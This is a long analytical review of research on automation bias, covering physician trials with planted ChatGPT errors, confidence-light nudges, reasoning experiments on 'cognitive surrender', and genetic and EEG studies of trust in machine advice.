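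The reasoning score depends heavily on which diagnosis the doctor chose. Three reviewers, who did not know which advice each doctor had received, gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence on each side and sensible next steps. But a trial record reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* allots up to 18 points to the top diagnosis and about one to most other items. If doctors could earn one point for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence on each of three diagnoses, the top diagnosis was worth 18 of 30 points. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave it only two points. Under those weights, the unadjusted gap would have been roughly eight points instead of 11.6. The heavier weight is defensible, because a wrong diagnosis usually matters more to a patient than an incomplete list of evidence.

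The averages also appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had correct advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those three, the unadjusted gap on the three cases with errors was twice as large, about 23 points, and doctors given wrong advice scored about 62% on them. The gap would be even larger among the doctors who consulted ChatGPT. But a doctor who noticed one error may have started to doubt the correct recommendations, in which case part of the gap came from the cases with correct advice.

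### Lost help or harm

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, measures automation bias as the gap between the two groups. But no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the lack of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. Two other trials compared doctors with and without AI, and their results lead to opposite estimates of how much of the gap was harm.

Qazi's team ran one of these trials shortly before and reported it in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Among 58 doctors in Pakistan, those who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after adjustment. In the other trial, which was American, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of their 50 doctors access to ChatGPT Plus, as described in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic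 Reasoning*. The median scores were 76.3% with ChatGPT Plus and 73.7% without it, according to UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?*

The table applies each trial's estimate of the benefit of AI to the 84.9% that doctors scored when all the advice was correct.

| Benefit of AI taken from | Benefit in points | Implied score without AI | Estimated score with wrong advice | Implied harm |
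|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani trial | 27.5 | 57% | 62% | None |
| US trial | 2.6 | 82% | 62% | About 20 points |

Neither row is a real baseline, because the trials may have differed in their doctors, case difficulty and scoring. The Pakistani doctors are the closer match, so much of the gap plausibly came from missing the help that correct advice would have given. The wrong advice probably also did some harm, since the Swedish doctors and students who diagnosed eardrums did worse with wrong advice than they had done alone on the same photographs.

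The low unaided scores in Pakistan also raise doubts about whether these doctors could have recognised the planted errors. Accepting an error is automation bias only if the doctor could have recognised it. According to MedPath, the researchers intended the errors to be subtle but "identifiable by trained doctors", which a group working without AI could have tested. A doctor who could not have diagnosed the case alone may accept a wrong diagnosis through lack of medical knowledge, which a course on chatbots would not fix.

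### What the training achieved

The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it can't show how much the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost twice as many.

Comparing trials does not fill this gap. The American researchers found a small, statistically uncertain benefit from AI and concluded that doctors need formal training in using it. The trained Pakistani doctors gained ten times as much. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that AI support may help more when combined with AI-literacy training. But without AI, the Pakistani doctors scored 31 points lower than the Americans, so they had far more room to improve. Even if training did increase the benefit, that would show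 that it helps doctors use good advice, not that it helps them reject bad advice, which is a different skill.

In a statement on the earlier Pakistani trial, LUMS calls training in critical evaluation essential for safe use. That trial couldn't establish this either, because the doctors without AI had taken the same 20-hour course as those with it. It did show that the course had not taught doctors to get the most from the AI, since GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. The doctors did outperform it in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributed to warning signs and contextual details that the AI had apparently missed. A course that only made doctors more suspicious of the AI might have preserved those successes, but it might also have led them to use less of its good advice, and they were already losing much more by not using good advice than they gained by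 overruling bad advice.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) studied 185 second-year medical students who had heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 were as accurate as before. The students who had been least accurate on their own improved most. Because the study recorded each student's answer before they saw the AI's, it can show which students the AI helped and which it harmed, unlike the trial of trained doctors. But every student attended the lecture, so the study can't show what training adds either.

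Hayden and colleagues also found that students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They interpret this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. The ratings are weak evidence for that, because students who change their answers after talking to a chatbot will naturally say it influenced them. The fact that 26 students got worse is better evidence, though some may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

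A direct test would randomly assign doctors to take the course before or after the experiment and give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. In Skitka's student experiment, which used this kind of design, a lesson about commission errors reduced them. The content of the course would matter too. Doctors in the Pakistani trial needed at least ten hours of prior training, including hands-on practice in evaluating a chatbot's output. Such practice could mean discussing a few examples or searching for planted mistakes. In the Berlin experiments, students learned more from experiencing failures than from hearing about them.

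### The "neurobiology" reading

Patel draws a stronger conclusion from the trial: "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." Patel argues that the doctors had learned to check the AI but still accepted its errors, so the cause must be more basic than a lack of knowledge. Patel adds that the brain is inclined to trust a machine once someone has said it is trustworthy.

The trial recorded diagnoses but did not measure brain activity, and several other explanations would also account for its result. A doctor may have learned how to check but not formed the habit, or may find the recommendation so convincing that deliberate thinking never starts. Some doctors may have checked but lacked the medical knowledge to find the mistake. The course had taught these doctors to evaluate the AI critically rather than to trust it, and about 30% of them did not consult it at all. The trial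 also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it cannot show that education failed to make a difference, which is the first step of the argument.

In the earlier Pakistani trial, doctors with GPT-4o spent an average of 604 seconds on each case and those without it spent 635, a difference of only six seconds after adjustment. These times don't show how much thought went into the diagnosis, so they don't settle whether the fast-thinking account is right. Doctors who simply accepted a ready answer might be expected to finish much sooner, but they could have spent the time writing prompts and reading replies.

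Patel's practical proposals do not depend on the neurological claim. One is to hide the AI's recommendation until the doctor has recorded an opinion, which could help doctors who have lost the habit of checking as much as those whose brains are disposed to trust machines.

### A traffic light beside each recommendation

In their follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested adding a nudge to the screen, a cue meant to steer people's behaviour while leaving them free to choose. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. This time both groups had the same wrong advice, but only one group also saw the nudge.

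The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions at the top of the panel, which the researchers hoped would remind doctors that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light. Three AI models produced the rating by stating how confident they were in the recommendation. The trial plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists these as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself, so only two of the three gave an outside opinion.

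The light was red if the models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. If the benchmark accuracy was 90%, for example, an average confidence of 85% would turn the light red, 95% would turn it orange, and 100% would turn it green.

| Confidence of the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
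| 100%, 100%, 99% | 99.7% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 86.7% | Red |

Low confidence from a single model could turn the light red, and a recommendation got a green light only if all three models were completely certain. Even with a green light, the screen kept a standard warning about AI mistakes.

Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from very small to about as large as the whole 14-point gap in the 2025 trial. The follow-up had no group with entirely correct advice, so it cannot show how much the wrong advice lowered scores or what share of that loss the nudge prevented. The 14-point gap from the 2025 trial may not apply, because the follow-up used a newer model.

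The abstract reports only one average difference across all six cases. That average could come from a gain of 15 points on the cases with wrong advice and no change on the rest. It could also come from a gain of 20 points on the cases with wrong advice and a loss of five on those with correct advice, if some red lights led doctors to reject good advice. In a clinic where 5% of recommendations were wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 0.8 points and the second would lower it by almost four. The researchers planned to compare the nudge's effect across the three colours, which would help show which pattern occurred, and they say they will release the participants' data when the article is published.

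### Thinking harder or following the light

The trial's higher scores could mean that the nudge made doctors think more carefully, or that it showed them which answers were doubtful. A doctor could improve by accepting every recommendation without a red light and looking for another diagnosis when the light was red. That doctor would be relying on the light instead of ChatGPT. If the light failed to turn red for a wrong recommendation, the doctor would have even less reason to check than without the light, and could make an omission error because no warning appeared.

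The benchmark figure is unlikely to account for most of the nudge's effect. It gave doctors one number for the whole session, but they had to find out which three of the six recommendations were wrong. The researchers had deliberately put errors in those three, so unless ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy was also near 50%, a doctor who matched their trust to it would have trusted the recommendations too much. The light could make trust more specific, in Lee and See's terms, by casting doubt on a particular recommendation. But every doctor with the nudge saw both the figure and the light, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

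The lights may also have helped by revealing that some of the experiment's advice was suspect. A doctor who saw a red light might have examined every recommendation more closely, while doctors in the other group had no such hint. Only the people scoring the answers were unaware of who had received the nudge, according to a trial record on Syfrah (2026). To test this explanation, researchers could give another group lights that appeared at random. If those doctors also improved, the cause would be greater caution, since random lights don't indicate which answers are wrong.

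Cases where the light is wrong would be equally revealing, because doctors who were thinking harder should catch more of the errors it missed than doctors with no light, while doctors who were following it should catch fewer. Records of how long they spent on each case would also help, though the Berlin students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis show that time and clicks are imperfect signs of thought.

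Either way, the result counts against the strongest version of the neurological claim, that neither instruction nor motivation can change the behaviour. The nudge was only information on a screen, and doctors apparently acted on it. The result is compatible with Patel's weaker position, that better systems work where training does not. But the trial can't compare better systems with training, because both groups had been trained.

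How well the light would work in practice depends on whether other models can spot the errors. In the trial, researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations, and GPT-5.1 may have readily given low ratings to diagnoses it would not have made itself. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes and may give them high ratings. Lower ratings from Claude and Gemini could still bring down the average, but a case that misleads one model may mislead all three, and the doctor would then see an orange or even a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

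## Reasoning tests with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that come closer to testing the fast-thinking account than the trials of doctors in Pakistan did. Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles that immediately bring a wrong answer to mind, offered them a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, and also measured how well people did without it. The trials in Pakistan could not show how wrong advice compares with no advice, or whether the doctors who accepted wrong diagnoses had thought about them.

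### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles are a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the original three questions to measure people's ability or disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents for the ball, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

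Shaw and Nave used seven questions of this kind, reworded to make them less familiar. Participants typed their answers and could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a chat window. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each question, made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The chatbot behaved normally on any other subject.

People who were told that the ball costs 10 cents could have caught the error by adding up the two prices, if they could do the arithmetic. Accepting the wrong answer counts as automation bias because evidence against it was available.

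Psychologists often call fast thinking System 1 and deliberate thinking System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning that an AI does. They distinguish two main ways of using it. In cognitive offloading, people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning themselves, as when they use a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny and no deliberate thinking. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better at the task.

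### What wrong advice cost

In the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory. Shaw and Nave gave 238 of them access to the chatbot, and the other 121 worked alone.

| | Consulted the chatbot | Followed it after consulting | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | 45.8% |
| Right advice available | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Wrong advice available | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

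The chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave's main measure of surrender is the difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice, which was almost 40 points. As in the earlier radiologist example, this difference combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, and here the benefit was larger.

These averages understate the effect on people who used the chatbot, because participants did not consult it on 46% of the puzzles. When right advice was available, people who consulted the chatbot and followed it account for about 50 of the 71 points. The other 21 points came from puzzles on which participants did not consult it, so they got about 45% of those right. The group without a chatbot did almost exactly as well, which suggests that people who asked for help would also have been right about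 46% of the time on their own. When they received wrong advice, they were right at most 20% of the time, which is at least 26 points lower.

By the same estimate, only about a third of the wrong answers people accepted replaced right ones. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that first comes to mind for each puzzle, so many participants would have given it anyway. The 79.8% acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how many errors the chatbot caused. A real chatbot's mistakes might also look stranger and be easier to doubt.

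Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Some of this increase was justified, because people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, and people without it got 46%. But confidence rose by about twice as much as accuracy, and it was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong advice.

### A 30-second limit

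If people accept wrong answers because they don't stop to think, a deadline should make them accept more. In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot for all but one puzzle, and about half had a 30-second limit for each puzzle.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed right advice after consulting | 80.3% | 67.4% |
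| Followed wrong advice after consulting | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The deadline made people worse at the puzzles, but it did not make them accept more wrong advice. They consulted the chatbot slightly less often, on 50% of puzzles instead of 54%. Typing a question and reading the reply takes time, so a deadline can make it harder to use a chatbot as well as harder to think. The pathologists with a ten-second countdown gave the AI slightly more weight, but they already had its estimate in front of them.

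Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude from their combined data that time pressure increased surrender. They compared people who accepted wrong advice with people who rejected it and found the right answer. Among cases in which people consulted a wrong chatbot, time pressure reduced the second group's share from about 18% to 6%. Most of that drop was offset by a rise, from about 6% to 14%, in the share who rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. The share who accepted the advice rose by only about four points.

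Shaw and Nave also say that right advice reduced the effect of the deadline. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy with right advice fell from 80.0% to 71.3% under the deadline, compared with a fall from 51.5% to 34.0% among people who used it once or never. But participants chose how often to use it, so these groups may have differed in other ways. When Shaw and Nave combined all three experiments and included everyone, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and with right advice available. Access to right advice raised scores with and without time pressure, but on average it did not reduce the loss.

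### Pay and feedback

The third experiment tested bonuses and feedback as a remedy, with 450 people recruited online. Just over half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told after every puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither. As before, everyone did one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
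|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right with right advice available | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right with wrong advice available | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected right advice after consulting | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting | 20.0% | 42.3% |

The combination made people reject wrong advice more than twice as often, without making them reject more of the right advice. A warning that only lowered trust would have made them reject more of both. These participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong advice, which suggests that at least some of them were checking. The result also contradicts the strongest neurological claim, that incentives have no effect.

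Yet people improved even more on the puzzle without the chatbot, by almost 22 points, so much of the benefit of the bonus and feedback may have come from people working harder on all the puzzles. Compared with the unaided puzzle, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points without the bonus and feedback and by about 19 points with them. Chance could easily produce that difference, since each person did only one unaided puzzle, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. Even with the bonus and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 58% of its wrong answers.

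The same people received both the pay and the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Pay gives people a reason to check, and they can learn from feedback that the puzzles are harder than they look and, if they followed the chatbot, that it makes mistakes. An employer who copied only the pay might get much less benefit. Immediate feedback is hard to provide in many jobs because someone has to know the right answer already.

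### Who followed wrong advice

Shaw and Nave also measured participants' trust in AI, their need for cognition and their fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and people who scored higher on the intelligence test were less likely to. In the second, trust again predicted following the chatbot, but intelligence did not.

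The analysis behind the second result covered right and wrong advice together, which weakens its apparent support for the attitude account. Someone who accepts more of the right advice and less of the wrong will look average in a count of all acceptances. When Shaw and Nave combined the experiments and looked only at wrong advice, more intelligent people accepted it less often.

For each trait, they estimated how it changed the odds of accepting wrong advice rather than rejecting it and finding the right answer. An increase of one standard deviation in trust, roughly the gap between an average person and someone at the 84th percentile, multiplied those odds by 4.4. The same increase in need for cognition cut the odds by about half, and the same increase in intelligence cut them by almost two-thirds.

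Trust had a stronger link to the results than willingness to make an effort did, whereas the fast-thinking account in its simplest form predicts the opposite. Need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, seemed to matter earlier, when people decided whether to consult the chatbot. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking consulted it less often, but were not clearly better at rejecting its errors once they had. In the second, frequent users trusted AI more than the others did, but were no less intelligent.

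This supports the attitude account better than the nurses' trust ratings did, because the questionnaire asked about AI in general, not about the advice people had just accepted. But participants answered it after the puzzles, so part of the link may exist because checking affected their trust, as with Skitka's students.

The protective effect of intelligence also raises doubts about what the puzzles measure, because a person may fail one through lack of thought or lack of mathematical skill. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, used response times to study errors on the original three questions and concluded that unwillingness to think plays only a limited role. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, question whether the test requires any ability that ordinary maths problems do not. If many participants could not have solved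 the puzzles with more thought, some of what Shaw and Nave call surrender was people relying on the only help they had.

Shaw and Nave did not recruit participants for their professional expertise. Unlike a pharmacist checking a dose, who has training and may have to answer for a mistake, the participants had little to lose. Their chatbot was also wrong about half the time, so the experiments provide little evidence about the habits people form over months with a system that rarely errs. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of the phenomenon, not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". He and Nave plan field studies in medicine, law and education.

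### Doubts about two kinds of thinking

Both the fast-thinking account and the System 3 theory build on a distinction between two kinds of thinking that many psychologists dispute. In the common version, one kind is unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient, and the other is the opposite in every respect. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, argue that this division lacks evidence, contradicts well-established findings and is incoherent. The features do not reliably occur together. A skilled typist, for example, finds the keys quickly and without effort, but types on purpose and can stop at will. Sherman and Klein (2023) argue that researchers must test how far a process has the features of either system.

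Defenders of the distinction reply that critics have attacked a version of it that current theories do not need. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Evans and Stanovich concede that some of the criticisms are valid against some theories, but they prefer a narrower theory in which rapid, automatic processes supply a default answer and reasoning may then intervene. *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), a reply to Melnikoff and Bargh, likewise calls their objections largely irrelevant to current research because the theory does not require two fixed lists of features.

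The fast-thinking account requires only the narrower theory. Cognitive surrender is harder to defend because Shaw and Nave define it as involving no deliberate thinking. But someone may think a little before giving up, for example by glancing at the chatbot's explanation and trying one step of the arithmetic.

Shaw and Nave infer surrender from people's answers. They count every acceptance of wrong advice, which gives a rate of 73% across the three experiments. The count includes people who worked through a puzzle, made the tempting mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed. They count a correct rejection as offloading, although a person who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle has not handed over any of the work. To tell which participants thought about the puzzle, the researchers would need to record an answer before giving the advice, or ask participants to think aloud.

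### Whether "surrender" adds anything

Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, argue that surrender is a new name for deference, as when a patient accepts a confident doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasons. They also consider the surrender theory self-defeating, because people cannot surrender to a system that is part of their own mind. They have a rival theory, System 0, in which AI filters and arranges information before a person starts to think.

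The second objection is mostly about the label. Shaw and Nave place System 3 outside the brain, and their results would be the same if they called it an adviser. The first objection is easier to test. Ganapini and colleagues think a confident human giving the same answers would probably produce the same behaviour, but Shaw and Nave did not include a human adviser for comparison. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones, so AI advice may at least have a stronger effect.

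Shaw and Nave use "automation bias" for specific errors and "surrender" for a broader dependence on AI. The distinction is useful because a student who copies a correct answer without thinking has surrendered but has made no error, so "automation bias" does not cover the case. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of maths students, uses the distinction to explain why generative AI reduced the knowledge that students retained when calculators and spreadsheets had not. The paper argues that the older tools left the reasoning to the student. This is an interpretation, since spending less time on the problems could reduce learning however carefully students examined the AI's answers.

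The new term "surrender" adds little in the chatbot experiments, because Shaw and Nave measure it as the acceptance of wrong advice that people could have checked, which is a commission error. They do contribute to research on automation bias by comparing people's performance with unaided performance and by letting people choose to ignore the chatbot.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people decline to answer when they cannot solve a problem. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all the questions wrong. Participants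 could always say that they did not know.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. In a repeat using recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In three further experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Unlike Shaw and Nave's participants, they received no feedback, so these experiments test the effect of pay alone. The table shows the last two experiments, in which a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question.

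| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no pay | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, pay | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice always shown, no pay | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice always shown, pay | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Pay made people somewhat more willing to decline and helped them resist the wrong advice. When advice was on request, they asked for it an average of 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. But the AI still cost them money. The payment rule implies that people with advice on request lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents without AI.

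Pay alone raised accuracy by five to seven points, less than the 15 points that pay and feedback together added in Shaw and Nave's experiment when the advice was wrong. Feedback may account for part of the difference. The tasks also differed. A person can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle by thinking harder but cannot work out the colour of a turtle that way.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the drop in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that. Someone who has forgotten a film, or never seen it, has no evidence against the AI's answer, so accepting it is overreliance but not automation bias, and might even be reasonable given what people expect from a chatbot. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all three got the one about a character's car wrong but were often right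 on the others.

In the experiment that measured confidence, people playing for money rated theirs at 74 out of 100 with AI and 38 without. When gains and losses are equal, answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. If participants meant their ratings as chances, most of their mistake was believing the AI, and answering was sensible given that belief. That also fits the attitude account better than the idea that people failed to consider whether to answer. However, they gave their ratings after answering, and a fluent reply may have produced the belief.

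The drop in right answers is stronger evidence of harm. Without pay, people were right 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% of the time with AI, averaged across the last three experiments. Some must have given up an answer they remembered or would have guessed. A sensible guess, such as "green" for the turtle, could count as right, and the AI's answers led people away from guesses like that.

The effect on how often people declined to answer was about as strong when the advice appeared automatically as when they had to request it. Shaw told Dolan that showing people an AI's answer is not the same as letting them decide whether to consult a live assistant. That is a fair point about studying how people use a chatbot, but the difference mattered little here.

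Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, whereas these participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The experiments included no human adviser, so they cannot confirm this difference. People can also move partway only if they start with an opinion and the question allows a compromise answer. A participant who didn't remember the turtle had no estimate to average with the AI's, and would probably have accepted a friend's confident answer too.

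## Brain recordings, genes and the claim of a neurological adaptation

The studies discussed so far recorded what people decided, and sometimes what they looked at, but not their brain activity. Patel and the You On AI Field Guide nevertheless describe automation bias as neurological, and the Field Guide says the brain prunes circuits a person stops using. Other researchers have looked for genes and brain signals associated with trusting or checking a machine, and for signs that people lose abilities after working with AI. Whether their findings support the claim depends on what "neurological" means.

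### Four meanings of "neurological"

In a trivial sense, all behaviour is neurological, and nobody needs an experiment to establish this.

Some people may have stable brain traits that make them more likely to accept errors. To show this, researchers would have to measure the trait, find that it predicts who accepts errors, and find the same link again in a larger group. They would need a further experiment to show that training cannot help people with the trait, because even a partly inherited problem can be correctable, as short-sightedness is with glasses.

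Repeated use of a machine might also retrain attention, as all learning does. A driver who gets used to a parking sensor may look over their shoulder less. To test this, researchers could follow people who use a machine over time and compare them with similar people who work without it. People who learn to skip a check can presumably learn to make it again, so adaptation in this sense is no reason to expect training to fail.

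In its strongest sense, "neurological adaptation" means that using a machine causes a lasting loss of ability. The Field Guide's remark about pruned circuits implies such a loss. Showing it would require testing people without the machine before they start using it, after long use, and again some time after they stop. They would also need a good reason to do their best in each test, because a lack of effort can look like a loss of skill.

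### A gene linked to checking

Evidence for a stable trait comes from *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012). The researchers studied DBH, the gene for an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. Nerve cells use both chemicals to send signals, and both affect working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. From 795 people whose genes they had tested, the researchers chose 50 with variants linked to low enzyme activity, and so to relatively more dopamine, and 50 with variants linked to high activity.

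Participants saw a map of friendly and enemy military units and had ten seconds to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. They did this 50 times alone, then 50 times with computer recommendations that were always right, and then 200 times with recommendations that were right 80% of the time. They could click a button to see the distances, which they needed to check a recommendation. The table shows how often they chose correctly alone and with the 80% reliable advice.

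| | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Right advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The high-activity group was about seven percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than when working alone, or roughly three extra errors in 40 decisions. The low-activity group did slightly better with wrong advice than alone. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may have hidden some of the harm in both groups.

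The low-activity group checked wrong recommendations more than twice as often as the high-activity group, but the two groups checked correct ones equally rarely. Nobody knew in advance which recommendations were wrong, so people who mainly checked the wrong ones must already have noticed something odd on the map. The groups therefore seem to have differed in how well they spotted suspicious advice rather than in a general habit of checking. That fits the researchers' suggestion that the low-activity group had better working memory, which they did not measure.

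The groups trusted the perfect advice about equally, but the low-activity group trusted the 80% reliable advice less. Across participants, those who checked more often reported less trust (a correlation of −0.64), as the attitude account predicts. However, like Skitka's students, participants gave their ratings after the decisions, so noticing errors may have lowered their trust. The similar ratings before the computer had made any errors suggest that the groups did not start out with different attitudes.

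The effect is large enough to call for caution. The groups differed by almost two standard deviations in how often they checked wrong advice, which is about the average height difference between men and women. A common gene variant usually explains less than 1% of the variation in a psychological trait. Comparing people from the two genetic extremes makes the effect look larger, but probably not enough to explain a gap this wide. The analysis also did not adjust for ancestry, which affects how common gene variants are and can be associated with differences in background unrelated to dopamine.

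Larger studies have often failed to confirm early single-gene findings like this one, including links to memory, personality and mental illness. Parasuraman and colleagues give COMT, another gene that affects dopamine, as an example. When other researchers combined the studies of COMT and mental abilities, they found weak and inconsistent associations. Parasuraman's team said their own result should be replicated, preferably in a bigger sample, before anyone drew firm conclusions about using genes to select or train staff.

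Even a successful replication would not support the claim that the brain adapts to automation. The participants had these gene variants long before they saw the computer's advice, so the variants could explain why people differ but not why someone gets worse with use.

### Brain signals when a machine errs

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the small voltage changes that arise when many nerve cells are active together. It shows precisely when activity changes but only roughly where. Other activity masks the response to a single event, so researchers usually repeat the event many times and average the recordings.

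In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) studied how people's brains respond to a machine's mistakes. They recruited 21 people and analysed brain recordings from 19. Participants watched four algorithms indicate whether an arrow pointed left or right. The researchers described two as the work of top programmers and two as the work of poor ones. In each pair, one algorithm was right 90% of the time and the other 60%.

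About 0.2 seconds after a mistake, the voltage dipped, which researchers usually interpret as automatic error detection. About 0.1 seconds later it rose, which they interpret as awareness of the error. Only the rise clearly depended on how reliable the algorithm was. The table shows the average voltage during the rise, in millionths of a volt.

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong | Difference |
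|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 0.2 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 60% accurate | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The rise was also larger when participants said they trusted the algorithm more, but this analysis did not control for the algorithm's accuracy. An algorithm that rarely errs earns more trust, and its errors are more surprising, so accuracy could explain both the trust and the signal. The stories about the programmers had no detectable effect on either signal. After watching each algorithm once, participants based their trust ratings on its performance.

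Errors by the more trusted algorithms produced the stronger response, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain stops registering errors by a machine that a person trusts. However, the errors in this experiment were obvious, and participants only had to watch and regularly report whether the algorithm's last answer had been right. A nurse or pilot with other work to do might never look at the evidence that shows an error.

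*Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, a preprint by Roeder that eLife published with its reviewers' comments, used a task with ambiguous answers because clear errors are unusual in real work. Thirty-four people judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, then saw what they believed was an AI's verdict on the same face. The researchers had programmed the verdict to agree with the participant 75% of the time. Disagreement produced stronger brain responses than agreement did. Brain activity before the verdict appeared also varied with changes in how reliable participants thought the AI was. This link was positive for 25 participants and negative for nine.

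The reviewers questioned whether the experiment measured trust in an AI at all. Participants judged the faces no better than chance, so some may have been guessing. The disagreements were random, so they gave participants no information about whether they were right. Participants saw the AI's verdict only after they had answered, so it could not influence their decisions. One reviewer also noted that the experiment had no non-AI comparison, so the signals could be a general response to uncertain feedback.

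Roeder's team replied that they had deliberately chosen faces people cannot tell apart, that participants believed the AI was making its own judgments, and that interviews after the experiment suggested participants had taken the task seriously. This answers the worry about random button-pressing fairly well, but the study still lacks a comparison, which could have been as simple as attributing the same verdicts to another person.

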